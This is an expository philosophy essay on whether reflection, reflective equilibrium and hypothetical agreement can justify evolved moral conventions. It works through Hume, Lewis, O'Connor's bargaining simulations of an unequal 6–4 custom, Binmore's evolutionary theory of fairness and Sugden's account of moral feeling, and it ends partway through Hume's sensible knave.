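# What reflection and hypothetical agreement add to evolved conventions

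## How conventions work, and why their authority is in question

A convention is a regularity in behaviour that each person has reason to follow as long as others do, where another regularity would also have worked. Americans drive on the right, for example, but driving on the left would also work if everyone did it. Philosophers usually count money and language as conventions too. Since David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, some have also included parts of morality, namely the rules about property, keeping promises and fair shares. Conventionalism is the view that at least some moral rules owe their content and their authority to conventions that a group in fact follows.

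The view explains a good deal about where such rules come from but has more trouble explaining their authority. People can adopt and keep following a rule because it coordinates their behaviour, but that history does not show that they ought to follow it. Some customs coordinate behaviour very well and treat part of the population badly. Philosophers who accept this have therefore looked for a test to add to the history, and three candidates recur: what people endorse on reflection, how well their moral judgments fit together, and what they would agree to under suitable conditions.

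### What makes a regularity a convention

Hume gave the example of two men rowing a boat, who have to pull in time and do so without exchanging promises, because each sees that keeping the stroke serves him as long as the other keeps it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that property works in a similar way on Hume's account, with people leaving one another in possession of their goods without needing a prior agreement.

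The American philosopher David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, turned this idea into a precise definition. *Convention for One* (2026), a paper arguing that a single person can have conventions with her own future self, still treats his account as arguably the received view. Lewis began from coordination problems. Suppose two people lose each other in New York and have no way of getting in touch. Any meeting place will do, provided both choose it. When the economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to students in the 1950s, a surprising number said they would go to Grand Central Station. The station stood out, and each could expect the other to notice that it did. If the plan works once, the precedent makes the station stand out more the next time. In the definition that Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, takes over from Lewis, a regularity is a convention in some group and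 some recurring situation when:

1. almost everyone conforms to it;
2. almost everyone expects nearly all the others to conform;
3. people rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. given that most people conform, almost everyone wants any further person to conform as well;
5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would want others to follow if most people followed that one.

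All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that others know it, and so on. The fifth clause captures what is arbitrary about conventions. The third limits the definition to cases where interests coincide. Verbeek drops it because moral rules mostly deal with situations where interests conflict. If fairness and property are conventions at all, they are conventions only in this broader sense.

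The definition draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of actions in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash.

An equilibrium need not be a convention or good for anyone. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. If they will deal with each other only once, each does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does. Both refuse and lose their harvests, though neither could have done better by acting differently alone. This outcome is the only equilibrium, so it fails Lewis's fifth clause. Verbeek shows that when the farmers are likely enough to meet again, either helping those who help or never helping can become a convention.

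### How two groups can arrive at a 6–4 custom

Suppose a society contains two visible groups, greens and yellows, and a green and a yellow repeatedly meet to divide 10 units of some good. Each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands total 10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) uses this game as a simple model of, for example, men and women dividing household labour. The payoffs are as follows, with the green's share first.

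| | Yellow demands 4 | Yellow demands 5 | Yellow demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Green demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Green demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Equal division is an equilibrium because a player who raises their demand from 5 to 6 gets nothing, and one who lowers it to 4 gets only 4. A 6–4 split is also an equilibrium. A yellow who asks for 5 when the green asks for 6 gets nothing instead of 4, and a green who asks for less gets less. The same reasoning makes 4–6 an equilibrium, with the roles exchanged. The 6–4 convention is the custom in which greens ask for 6, yellows ask for 4, and everybody expects this.

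Such a custom could hardly arise in a population without groups. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, surveys two decades of models in which simulated people learn or imitate whatever strategies do well. When the models have no groups, the usual result is equal division, because it is efficient. If everyone asks for 6, every meeting fails, and if everyone asks for 4, every meeting leaves 2 units unclaimed, so 5 is the only demand everyone can make without waste. Equal division loses this advantage when groups are visible, because two strangers can apply the rule "Greens ask for 6, yellows for 4" at a glance, and it wastes nothing either.

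Much of this work builds on an early simulation in Axtell, Epstein and Young's *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000), which used demands of 30, 50 and 70 percent in place of 4, 5 and 6. Each simulated person remembered what recent partners from each group had demanded, assumed that the next partner would behave like the remembered ones, and made the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally a person picked a demand at random. The two groups had the same memory, rule of behaviour and initial claim to the goods. In one run, with 50 people in each group, the population had settled after 225 periods on equal division within each group and a 70–30 split between the groups. Another run, from a different random start, ended close to equal division both within and between the groups.

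The 4–5–6 game shows how chance can become custom. A demand of 4 always succeeds, so it is worth 4. A demand of 5 succeeds only against partners who ask for 4 or 5, so its expected value drops below 4 once more than one partner in five asks for 6. If a yellow remembers ten greens, three of whom happened to demand 6, asking for 5 is worth 3.5 on average, and the yellow's best demand is 4 unless the other seven greens all asked for 4. Greens who meet several such yellows learn that yellows tend to ask for 4. Once more than five-sixths of the yellows they remember asked for 4, and the rest for 5, the greens' best demand is 6, and each side's demands then confirm what the other side expects.

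Effort, need and skill play no part in that sequence, but group size can. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O’Connor (2017) varied the relative size of the groups in simulations of this kind. When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10, the smaller group became more likely to end up with the low share as it shrank. Its members meet the other group more often than members of the larger group do, so they learn sooner how to deal with it and tend to settle early on the safe demand. With a low demand of 1 or 2, the effect reversed. Power matters too. According to O’Connor’s survey, groups with more to fall back on when bargaining fails tend to end up with more, since they lose little by holding out.

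This result can also arise when the partners have to work for the goods, so that one could deserve more than the other. Cochran and O'Connor added a first stage in which the partners must produce the 10 units, each contributing a little, a moderate or a large amount of work. In one stable outcome, one group does most of the work and takes 4 while the other does less and takes 6. In most of the versions they examined, reward failed to match work much more often than it matched, and letting people adjust their demands to their partner's contribution did little to change this.

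These results come from very simple learners with a handful of options, and they cannot show that any actual custom arose in this way. They do show how little is needed for an unequal custom to arise. O'Connor (2025), in *Dynamics of Inequity*, lists three preconditions: people recognise social categories, they adjust their behaviour to them, and they learn. The unequal outcome is not inevitable. Axtell and his co-authors prove that equal division is the most stable state in the very long run, given long enough memories and a large enough population. But the long run may be longer than any society lasts. Even with ten people in each group, escapes from a class-divided state were too rare for them to study systematically.

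The same arithmetic explains why the 6–4 convention persists. A yellow who holds out alone for 5 gets nothing. If more than a sixth of yellows held out together, greens would do better to ask for 5, but the yellows holding out would get nothing until the greens noticed. O'Connor suggests that this is one reason social change so often takes protest and organised resistance, while moral education alone achieves little.

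### Three questions about one custom

The 6–4 convention exists because some early meetings happened to go one way. A yellow benefits from following it because greens will demand 6, so a yellow who asks for more than 4 gets nothing. These explanations leave open whether yellows ought to accept 4 and whether greens ought to take 6.

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, at the end of the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv’d from Reason*, Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second kind follows from the first. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap. The fact that greens everywhere demand 6, and yellows who resist get nothing, does not imply that yellows ought to give way. That conclusion needs another premise, such as “people ought to follow customs on which others rely”, which is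 itself about what ought to be.

Verbeek accepts a version of this division. He argues that conventionalism has a persuasive answer to why someone should comply with an existing convention, which is that complying is rational given what everyone else expects and does. But it has no comparable answer to what justifies the convention. In the case of the yellows, even the first answer is weaker than it looks. They have a reason to ask for 4 in much the same sense that a traveller has a reason to hand a robber his purse, and no one would conclude that a yellow who tried for 5 had done something wrong.

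A custom's history can still take away a justification for it. If greens defend their 6 units as the natural reward of superior ability, showing that their share arose from chance meetings removes that defence. A review of O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly concludes that if the division of labour between men and women is conventional, no appeal to nature justifies the inequality that comes with it. Removing a bad defence does not, however, show that the custom is wrong.

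### What conventionalists want to avoid, and what it costs them

One blunt way to close the gap is to adopt non-naturalism, the view that there are moral or normative truths that do not reduce to natural facts and do not depend on anyone's attitudes. A non-naturalist can say that the 6–4 split is unfair and would be unfair even if every green and every yellow approved of it. Naturalism, as used here, is the view that moral facts, if there are any, are facts of the kind the sciences study. A naturalist who calls the split unfair might mean that it leaves yellows poorer and resentful, or that people who understood it would object.

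Much of the appeal of conventionalism is that it needs no moral truths beyond the conventions themselves. Verbeek credits the influence of Lewis's book to its account of how norms could arise and give people real reasons to act, with no need for “normative facts or other metaphysically suspicious entities”. Hume had rejected an earlier doctrine of such truths, which held that actions have an eternal fitness or unfitness that any rational being can perceive. He argued that morality moves people to act and reason by itself does not, so morality cannot be a discovery of reason alone. He also gave the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent. If wrongness consisted in that relation, the sapling's act would be wrong too, yet nobody finds the sapling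 wicked.

A custom is hard to criticise if conventions are the only source of a rule's authority. A yellow who complains about the 6–4 convention then seems to be saying only that she would like a different one. Gilbert Harman's moral theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a clear case, holds that moral statements are true only relative to a society's conventions, so infanticide may be horrific by the standards of one society and routine by those of another. Many people, including many who distrust non-natural truths, find this hard to accept.

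Conventionalists can still criticize some conventions. Verbeek points out that a convention can be worse than its rivals for everybody who follows it, as a 26-syllable word for “cat” would be, or a habit of meeting in New Jersey after losing each other in Manhattan. But this kind of criticism does not help the yellows. The 6–4 convention wastes nothing, so greens would lose every unit that yellows gained by changing it.

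Other conventionalists build a moral condition into the theory. Nieswandt (2018), in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, takes up the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's question of why the reproach that you broke your promise weighs any more than the reproach that you eat peas with your knife. On Nieswandt's account, a person must keep a promise simply because she gave it and the rules of promising say so, provided that promising is a justified practice. *All Together Now* arrives at a similar condition by comparing the duty to keep promises with the supposed duty to bind one's daughters' feet. Both are, or were, norms that people expected one another to meet. According to the paper, such a norm binds by default, but it has no moral force if observing it typically violates overriding moral considerations. Both proposals seem sensible, but both need a standard that convention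 does not supply to decide which conventions bind. The economist Ken Binmore hopes to find that standard in evolution itself, by treating fairness as an evolved way of choosing among equilibria.

### Three procedures for judging a convention

Philosophers have proposed three procedures that might supply a standard without appealing to independent moral truths. Each gives weight to how people would respond under better conditions, such as fuller information or greater impartiality. This is called idealization, and critics question whether it has any point unless independent moral truths exist.

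A rule or disposition passes the reflective-endorsement test if people still approve of it once they understand what it is, where it came from and what it does. For example, greens and yellows who had attributed the 6–4 split to merit would learn about the chance meetings and what people lose by holding out. The split passes if they still approve of it.

Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach when they have adjusted their particular judgments, general principles and background beliefs until these fit together. It is unrelated to equilibrium in game theory. Someone may think that the 6–4 split is acceptable, that shares should follow contribution, and that greens and yellows contribute equally. She cannot consistently keep all three views, and the method is to work out which to revise.

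A hypothetical contract justifies a rule by showing that specified people would agree to it under specified conditions. The "natural" social contracts in O'Connor's survey are instead patterns that actually emerged, whether or not they are fair. Whether greens and yellows would agree to 6–4 depends on who the parties to the agreement are, what they know, and what happens if they fail to agree.

The original position, which the American philosopher John Rawls made famous, is a hypothetical contract in which the parties do not know which place in society they will occupy. A party with an equal chance of being green or yellow can expect an average of 5 units under either the 5–5 or the 6–4 custom, but only the 5–5 custom guarantees 5. Anyone for whom the risk of getting 4 outweighs the chance of getting 6 will choose equal division.

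## Fairness as an evolved way of choosing among equilibria

*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007) argues that the original position is a stylized version of a procedure people already use, mostly without noticing, to settle who goes through a door first or how much to take of a dish when there isn't enough for everyone. On his view, someone who asks what people would agree to in the original position is not stepping outside custom to judge it. If he is right, conventions need no supplement from moral philosophy, because evolution has already equipped people with a way of choosing among them.

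### Why repeated play leaves too many stable customs

Hume's two farmers, who refuse to help each other and lose their harvests, are in a Prisoners' Dilemma. In Binmore's version, Adam and Eve each choose between "dove" (cooperate) and "hawk" (take advantage). Two doves get 2 each, and two hawks get 1 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each gets 1 more by playing hawk than by playing dove, so if they meet only once, both play hawk.

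Now suppose they keep meeting, and each plays dove until the other plays hawk, then plays hawk from then on. A player who cheats gets 1 unit more today but 1 unit less at every later meeting. If another meeting is always more likely than not, and the players care about later payoffs as much as present ones, neither gains by cheating. They can cooperate without trusting each other and without anyone to enforce the arrangement.

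In the early 1950s several game theorists independently proved a general version of this result, now known as the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoners' Dilemma it is 1. According to the theorem, if players are patient, expect to keep meeting and can monitor one another, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. They can also take turns. If a couple like different evenings out, and each evening gives 2 to the one who gets their way and 1 to the other, they can alternate and average 1.5 each.

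Punishment can be milder than playing hawk for ever. Binmore thinks most of it is so slight that neither side is aware of it, as when people turn a shoulder away or greet someone a little more gruffly. He treats laws as well-codified conventions. Police officers and judges are players too, and they enforce a law in the long run only if they have their own reasons to.

The folk theorem explains how selfish people can cooperate, but not which of many possible arrangements they will adopt. If greens and yellows could demand any share of their 10 units, repeated play could sustain 5–5, 6–4 or 9–1. All three splits use the full 10 units, so ruling out waste would not narrow the choice. A leader could choose for everyone, but Binmore holds that our foraging ancestors had no leaders. They therefore needed another way to choose, and he thinks that fairness is our name for it.

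### From sharing food to the original position

Binmore traces the device to food-sharing. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die, and a hungry bat begs blood from a roostmate. Unrelated bats share as well, mostly with those that have shared with them before. In effect, the bats insure one another against hunger, and repeated play enforces the arrangement.

Two human foragers who struck a bargain of this kind would not know which of them would come home without food on a given day, so each would have to consider how the terms treated both the lucky one and the unlucky one. This is close to the original position, except that a forager thinks about people she might really become, while a party in the original position imagines that she might turn out to be somebody else.

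Binmore admits that he is guessing about how people crossed that gap. Natural selection leads animals to care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share, so a full cousin's welfare counts one-eighth as much as one's own. Family members are therefore used to weighing one another's interests. He suggests that foragers then began, partly by mistake, to treat outsiders as honorary relatives. Most such mistakes would have left them worse off, but a few happened to produce a stable arrangement with strangers, and those survived.

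The procedure requires what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another. *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* (Ślepowroński, 2025) repeats Binmore's example of someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple, knowing that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples and does not mind being naked. The person making the comparison must imagine each situation with the tastes of the person in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, such preferences amount to a rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's, where utility is a number representing how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Binmore expresses this rate by assigning each person a positive number, called their social index.

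He compares fairness to language. He thinks every human group has the same underlying procedure because it is in our genes, but each culture supplies its own indices, which people pick up by imitating those they admire. As evidence for the shared procedure, he cites anthropologists' reports on pure hunter-gatherer societies from the Kalahari to Greenland. These societies had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. But their members hoarded when they could get away with it, and shared because the others watched them enviously and punished those who did not.

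This evidence is suggestive at best. Ślepowroński points out that foraging societies vary a good deal, and that their members mock, ostracize and sometimes kill people who try to accumulate power. If equality needs that much enforcement, the desire to dominate may be as natural to humans as the desire for fair shares.

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, finds a deeper problem in Binmore's account. Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves and their kin, so foragers must have watched one another closely enough to deter cheats. But people in such close contact could have bargained, each using whatever strength they had. A gene that made its bearer imagine being someone else would have put her at a disadvantage against harder bargainers. If foragers were instead often out of sight, free to eat some of the honey they found and hide the rest, a sense of fairness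 might have been useful, but selfish people would have cheated too often for cooperation to last. Seabright proposes dropping the assumption of selfishness. Even a few people who return kindness and punish cheats, even when they lose by it, give everyone else a reason to behave well. He thinks Binmore's framework could accommodate this change, so his objection weakens the account of human motives more than the idea that fairness is a way of choosing among equilibria.

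### Social indices and the Meeting Game

According to Binmore, what the parties would agree to in the original position depends on whether anyone can enforce the agreement. If an outside power could, they would maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utility, as a utilitarian would. He thinks early humans had no such power. In his version, as the economist Robert Sugden explains in a commentary printed with Binmore's lecture, anyone who dislikes the result after learning who she is can demand that the parties start again. If the terms make it better to be Adam than Eve, whoever turns out to be Eve will ask for another draw. The only terms that nobody wants to reopen are those that make the two places equally good, as measured by the social indices.

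Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, puts the resulting rule in a formula. Let x be what a person gets under the agreement, s what the person gets under the status quo, and w the person's social index, with A for Adam and E for Eve. The fair outcome is the efficient one at which

(x_A − s_A) / w_A = (x_E − s_E) / w_E

Each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to their social index. Binmore calls this the egalitarian solution, although the gains are equal only when the indices are equal. Psychologists who studied how people share a surplus arrived at much the same rule, with gains proportional to some measure of each person's worth. They could not say in general what determines that worth, and Binmore offers his theory partly to explain it.

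Binmore's Meeting Game shows how the rule works. Adam and Eve want to meet and can choose from ten locations. If they cannot agree on one, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2, so the status quo is (4, 2). The payoffs in the table are Binmore's, and the last three columns follow from them.

| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4 | 34 | – |
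| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12 | 32 | 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 504 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 576 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42 | −2 | – |

Adam would rather not meet than go to location 1, and Eve feels the same about location 10. With equal indices, the egalitarian solution is location 6, where the payoffs are (28, 26) and each gains 24.

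Two hard-headed bargainers would choose a different location. The Nash bargaining solution predicts what rational people with equal bargaining skill would agree to if each tried to get as much as possible. It selects the outcome with the largest product of gains. Here that is location 7, with payoffs of (34, 22), where the gains are 30 and 20 and their product is 600.

The Nash solution does not depend on comparing Adam's satisfaction with Eve's. If we doubled all the numbers on Adam's scale, every product would double and location 7 would still have the largest. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010) takes this to show that the solution has no moral content, since it ignores how much each person really benefits. The egalitarian solution does require comparing Adam's satisfaction with Eve's, and the indices make that possible.

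Changing the indices changes what counts as fair. If Adam's index is 2 and Eve's is 1, Adam's gain has to be twice Eve's. No single location achieves this, but meeting at location 8 five times out of seven and at location 7 the other two does so on average. A high index therefore helps its holder here, but hurts them under the utilitarian rule, which divides each person's payoff by their index before adding the results. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the utilitarian choice with the same indices is location 3, where Eve does very well and Adam does not.

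According to Le Pargneux's (2025) summary of Binmore's theory in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, ability and need should raise a person's index, while effort and social status should lower it. Status also raises what a person gets without an agreement. The theory therefore makes the rather surprising prediction that people will think it fair for someone of high status to take the smaller part of a new gain, though that person starts out with more.

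### How fairness comes to mirror bargaining power

Binmore expects that, as long as the situation does not change, social evolution will alter how people perceive one another's worth, and therefore the indices, until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash solution. In the Meeting Game, this happens when the ratio of Adam's index to Eve's is 3 to 2, since 30/3 and 20/2 are both 10.

That ratio can be worked out from the gains at location 7 alone, without knowing anything about Adam's merits. Once culture has settled on it, Adam and Eve will sincerely call location 7 fair, though they would have ended up there by bargaining without any thought of fairness. In a stable society, then, what people call fair comes to reflect bargaining power. The norm still saves them from haggling, and it may temporarily affect the outcome when circumstances change, because people will apply the old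 indices until their culture adjusts.

Greens and yellows could regard one another as equals in every respect, apply Binmore's rule correctly, and conclude that greens should have 6 units and yellows 4, as in the 6–4 convention. Suppose that greens can secure 2 units without any agreement and yellows can secure nothing, and treat units as utility. Equal division then gives greens a gain of 3 and yellows a gain of 5, with a product of 15. A 7–3 split gives gains of 5 and 3, with the same product. The 6–4 split gives each side a gain of 4, with a product of 16, so it is both the Nash solution and the egalitarian solution with equal indices.

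The inequality comes from the status quo, which the procedure takes as given. Rawls designed the original position to exclude such advantages. Ślepowroński notes that they still affect the outcome in Binmore's version, through what people have before they bargain and through indices that reflect existing inequalities of power. A yellow who had absorbed her society's indices could still find nothing wrong with the split, no matter how vividly she imagined being a green.

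Binmore's prediction fits a 6–4 custom that arose by chance less well. If neither group can secure anything on its own, the Nash solution is 5–5, and the indices of 3 to 2 that would make 6–4 seem fair should drift back to equality. Yet in simulations by Axtell and his co-authors, lopsided splits between groups with identical resources could last a very long time. Binmore does allow for luck, writing in a passage Le Pargneux quotes that the indices reflect "historical accidents frozen into the power structure". But if the effects of accidents can last for centuries, we cannot infer that a split matches anyone's present bargaining power just because people think it fair.

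People with no power at all are in the worst position. Seabright observes that slaves cannot walk away from the social contract, and suggests that this may explain why so many societies between the start of farming and modern industry were so unequal. *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden 2019) discusses a passage in which Hume imagines creatures who are rational but too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. Hume thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not, strictly speaking, justice. He noticed, uneasily, that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of America this way.

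The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a theory that gives infants or severely disabled people none of the benefits of justice is not a proper theory of justice. Sugden replies that Hume never meant justice to cover the whole of morality. On Hume's view, a father's duty to look after his children comes from natural affection and binds him as strictly as a debt. This answer is less useful to Binmore, who, according to Ślepowroński, thinks altruism cannot solve the problems that matter in a modern society.

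### Using an evolved tool for reform

Binmore still thinks fairness is worth using. In the 2006 paper, he calls it "a tool supplied by Nature" and proposes using it to improve our lives, much as we use whatever is in the toolbox to repair a house. He hopes that fairness, which now settles small disputes, could help people reach stable compromises on large political questions.

Binmore adds that reformers have to take the indices as they find them, a condition many of them will dislike. He argues that nobody will accept a reform on grounds of fairness if its benefits and burdens seem unfair by the standards they are used to. He therefore thinks reformers should first work out which social contracts are achievable, and then ask which of those is best. He doubts that anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in the ancient world, when even Aristotle thought that barbarians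 were natural slaves.

When critics ask by what authority he prefers one society to another, Binmore answers that neither he nor anyone else has any. He regards his hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing, but argues that if enough people with similar hopes gain enough power, they can change the social contract simply because they want to.

This is the strongest case for adding nothing to evolved conventions. It explains why fairness matters so much to people without requiring anyone to believe in moral truths. It also suggests that a yellow reformer would probably achieve more by changing what each group can secure alone than by preaching equality while the greens keep their advantage. If the greens lost the 2 units they can secure alone, or if a strike fund guaranteed the yellows 2 units of their own, the Nash solution would become 5–5, and on Binmore's account people's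 sense of fairness would eventually adjust to match.

But the theory gives her no reason to want 5–5, because 6–4 is already fair by the standard she and the greens share. Her dissatisfaction, like the greens' contentment, is one more accident of personal history.

Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that this leaves Binmore open to moral scepticism. In a passage that Ślepowroński quotes, Hédoin asks why anyone who accepts Binmore's account should still think their beliefs about fairness are justified. Someone who learns that her sense of a fair share came from past power relations has lost a reason to trust it. Hédoin considers a conventionalist reply on Binmore's behalf, but thinks it reduces morality to patterns of behaviour. There would then be "nothing special about morality", and fairness would be one more regularity that people follow. He prefers forms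 of conventionalism that emphasize the reasons that establish a convention.

Binmore would probably accept much of this. He already compares fairness to driving on the right, and denies that there is any source of moral authority to lose. Hédoin's objection is more serious for anyone who hoped the theory would explain why people should respect a fairness norm when they could safely ignore it. Nieswandt lists Binmore among the usual targets of a related complaint, that conventionalists give the wrong reasons for our duties. According to this complaint, if I break a promise to you, what makes it wrong should be the damage to you, not the damage to the practice of promising.

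Ślepowroński accepts all of Binmore's evolutionary account for the sake of argument, but denies that it supports egalitarian reform. Binmore repeatedly warns against drawing conclusions about whole societies from the habits of small, close-knit groups. He says that people who cooperate in one-off laboratory games are confused, because they are applying fairness outside the setting for which it evolved. A national programme of redistribution is also outside that setting. Most of the foragers in Binmore's examples ate their food within days of finding it, while farmers and industrial workers have to store and invest. Binmore also writes that cultural habits have overwritten our forager dispositions and made us far more productive. A reader could reasonably conclude that the appeal of equal shares is left over from a foraging way of life.

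Ślepowroński adds that fairness competes with other ways of coordinating people, such as prices, courts, chains of command and the wish for a good reputation, some of which work among millions of strangers. Binmore hardly compares fairness with any of these, so even if his history is correct, it may explain only why fairness feels like the natural choice. This objection leaves the case for fairness on a large scale unproven but does not refute it, because Ślepowroński does not show that the alternatives would better divide what people produce.

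He proposes letting fairness govern local matters, where people know one another and make similar comparisons, and leaving larger tasks to markets and law. He adds that such a system would need basic rights, including a right to leave, so that local ideas of fairness do not entrench something like a caste. These rights would have to guard against arrangements like the 6–4 convention, and evolved fairness cannot supply the standard for choosing the rights.

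### How conventions come to carry blame

Sugden agrees with Binmore that philosophers have no special access to moral truths, but he doubts that ordinary people work out hypothetical bargains. His commentary on Binmore's lecture gives the example of two drivers who meet at a crossroads, where one wants to turn across the oncoming driver's path. If Binmore were right, each would have to work out what the two would have agreed to without knowing which driver they were, and allow for how each compares the other's interests with their own. In Sugden's experience, whoever arrives first goes first. He follows this rule because he expects others to, and he thinks it unfair when someone pushes in because he was relying on the rule and the breach harms him. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and to apply to other situations, and its success had little to do with what ideal bargainers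 would choose.

Binmore replies that he too thinks norms usually emerge gradually, through cultural evolution. He insists that an equilibrium can be understood either as what rational players would choose or as the point where an evolutionary process stops, so people can arrive at the result of a bargain without calculating anything. He concedes that this method is speculative. Le Pargneux describes a similar theory from recent psychology, in which people follow precedents and simple rules as low-effort approximations to what they would have negotiated. That would explain how drivers manage at a crossroads without stopping to think. It also makes Binmore's view hard to test in such cases, since drivers who had never approximated any bargain might behave the same way.

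Sugden's own explanation of moral feeling needs much less. According to Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, a rule is likely to acquire moral force if:

1. everyone, or almost everyone, in the community follows it;
2. anyone who follows it has an interest in the people they deal with following it too.

In his 2019 paper, Sugden finds the basis of a similar account in Hume. People first come to respect one another's possessions because they benefit from doing so. In a large society, the benefit of keeping the rules is more remote, and people are tempted to break them. Those who see someone suffer from a breach sympathize with the victim and disapprove of the offender. For Hume, the moral obligation to keep the rules consists only of this disapproval. Sugden stresses Hume's wording, "what we now call the rules of justice and equity". He reads Hume as explaining why people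 apply the word "justice" to certain rules, without assuming that justice already existed for their feelings to detect.

The 6–4 convention meets Sugden's conditions unevenly. Suppose again that both sides get nothing when their demands clash. A green who asks for 6 depends on the yellow to ask for 4, and will resent a yellow who asks for 5 and leaves them both with nothing. A yellow who asks for 4 always gets it, so she has no such interest in greens keeping to their part, and no such ground for resentment if they don't.

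The split may not count as a convention in Hume's sense. On Sugden's reconstruction of that sense, everyone must prefer general obedience to the rule over having no rule. A yellow could ask for 4 and get it without any rule, so caution alone would get her as much as the convention does. She benefits from the convention only if life without a rule would be a free-for-all in which people act without even ordinary prudence, which is roughly how Vanderschraaf imagines it. Sugden does not specify what life without a rule would be like.

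People could still morally blame the yellow who asks for an equal share. An onlooker at the failed meeting sees a green who did what greens always do and got nothing because a yellow broke with custom. The onlooker is likely to side with the green, and other yellows may well do the same. Sugden's account explains these reactions without implying that the split deserves this support. A yellow who feels guilty about asking for 5 has correctly sensed what others expect, but she may not know how they came to expect it, or whether she would still feel guilty if she did.

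## Asking whether people endorse a rule they understand

A yellow who feels guilty about asking for 5 could apply the reflective-endorsement test to the 6–4 convention. She would find out where the convention came from and what it does, then ask whether she still approves of it. But she would be judging it with her existing attitudes, many of which she learned under that same convention.

### Hume's argument that the moral sense approves of itself

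In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of the *Treatise*, Hume claims that our moral sense grows stronger when we examine it. He has argued that moral approval comes from sympathy, since we like qualities that benefit people because we share some of their pleasure. He thinks anyone who learns this will approve of sympathy too, and find "nothing but what is great and good" in the origin of their moral feelings. Philosophers who treat the moral sense as a bare instinct can also defend virtue, but they cannot add that we approve of the source of our moral approval.

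Hume extends the argument to justice, which he regards as a human invention. He acknowledges that most inventions go out of fashion, but argues that justice will last because the interest behind it is the greatest imaginable, is the same at all times and places, and could not be served by any other invention. This is a good argument for having some rules of property, but a much weaker one for any particular rule. A convention always has a workable rival, so a yellow could agree with all of this and still object to getting 4.

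In *The Sources of Normativity*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1994) reconstructs Hume's remarks as a test of whether moral claims have authority over us. Her example is someone whom morality requires to face something terrible, such as death, and who wants to know whether she really must. Telling her that the obligation is real and part of the nature of things doesn't help, because she has come to doubt that. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume instead asks whether we have reason to be glad of our moral feelings and to let them govern us.

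She finds in the *Treatise* a rule that any mental faculty's verdicts have authority if the faculty approves of itself when it examines its own workings. The moral sense passes this test, but human understanding fails it because, on Hume's account, the longer we ask whether our reasoning is reliable, the less we believe its results.

Self-approval might seem too easy a test, since a moral sense that favoured malice could presumably approve of itself too. Francis Hutcheson, from whom Korsgaard thinks Hume got the idea, answered a similar objection by arguing that we can call things good or bad from only a few points of view: the moral sense itself, goodwill towards others, and our own interest. We can judge each from the others, but not from outside all three. In his later work, Hume asks whether virtue is in our interest. He answers that benevolent wishes are pleasant to have and satisfying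 to fulfil, and that they make other people like us. Korsgaard takes him to conclude that morality survives every challenge a human being could intelligibly make to it.

Gill (1996), in *A Philosopher in his Closet*, disputes this reading and denies that Hume was trying to justify morality at all. Hume compares his work to that of an anatomist, who explains how the parts fit together and leaves it to painters to make them attractive. The test is worth examining whether or not Hume intended it.

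### The sensible knave and the dishonest lawyer

An objection is most likely to come from self-interest, one of the points of view Hutcheson listed. In the conclusion of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who generally observes the rules of property but breaks them whenever he can profit without doing the system much damage. Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will probably not find a convincing one. He says that honest people's aversion to treachery outweighs any profit, and that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and lose their reputation. Even those who never get caught, he adds, have given up their good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

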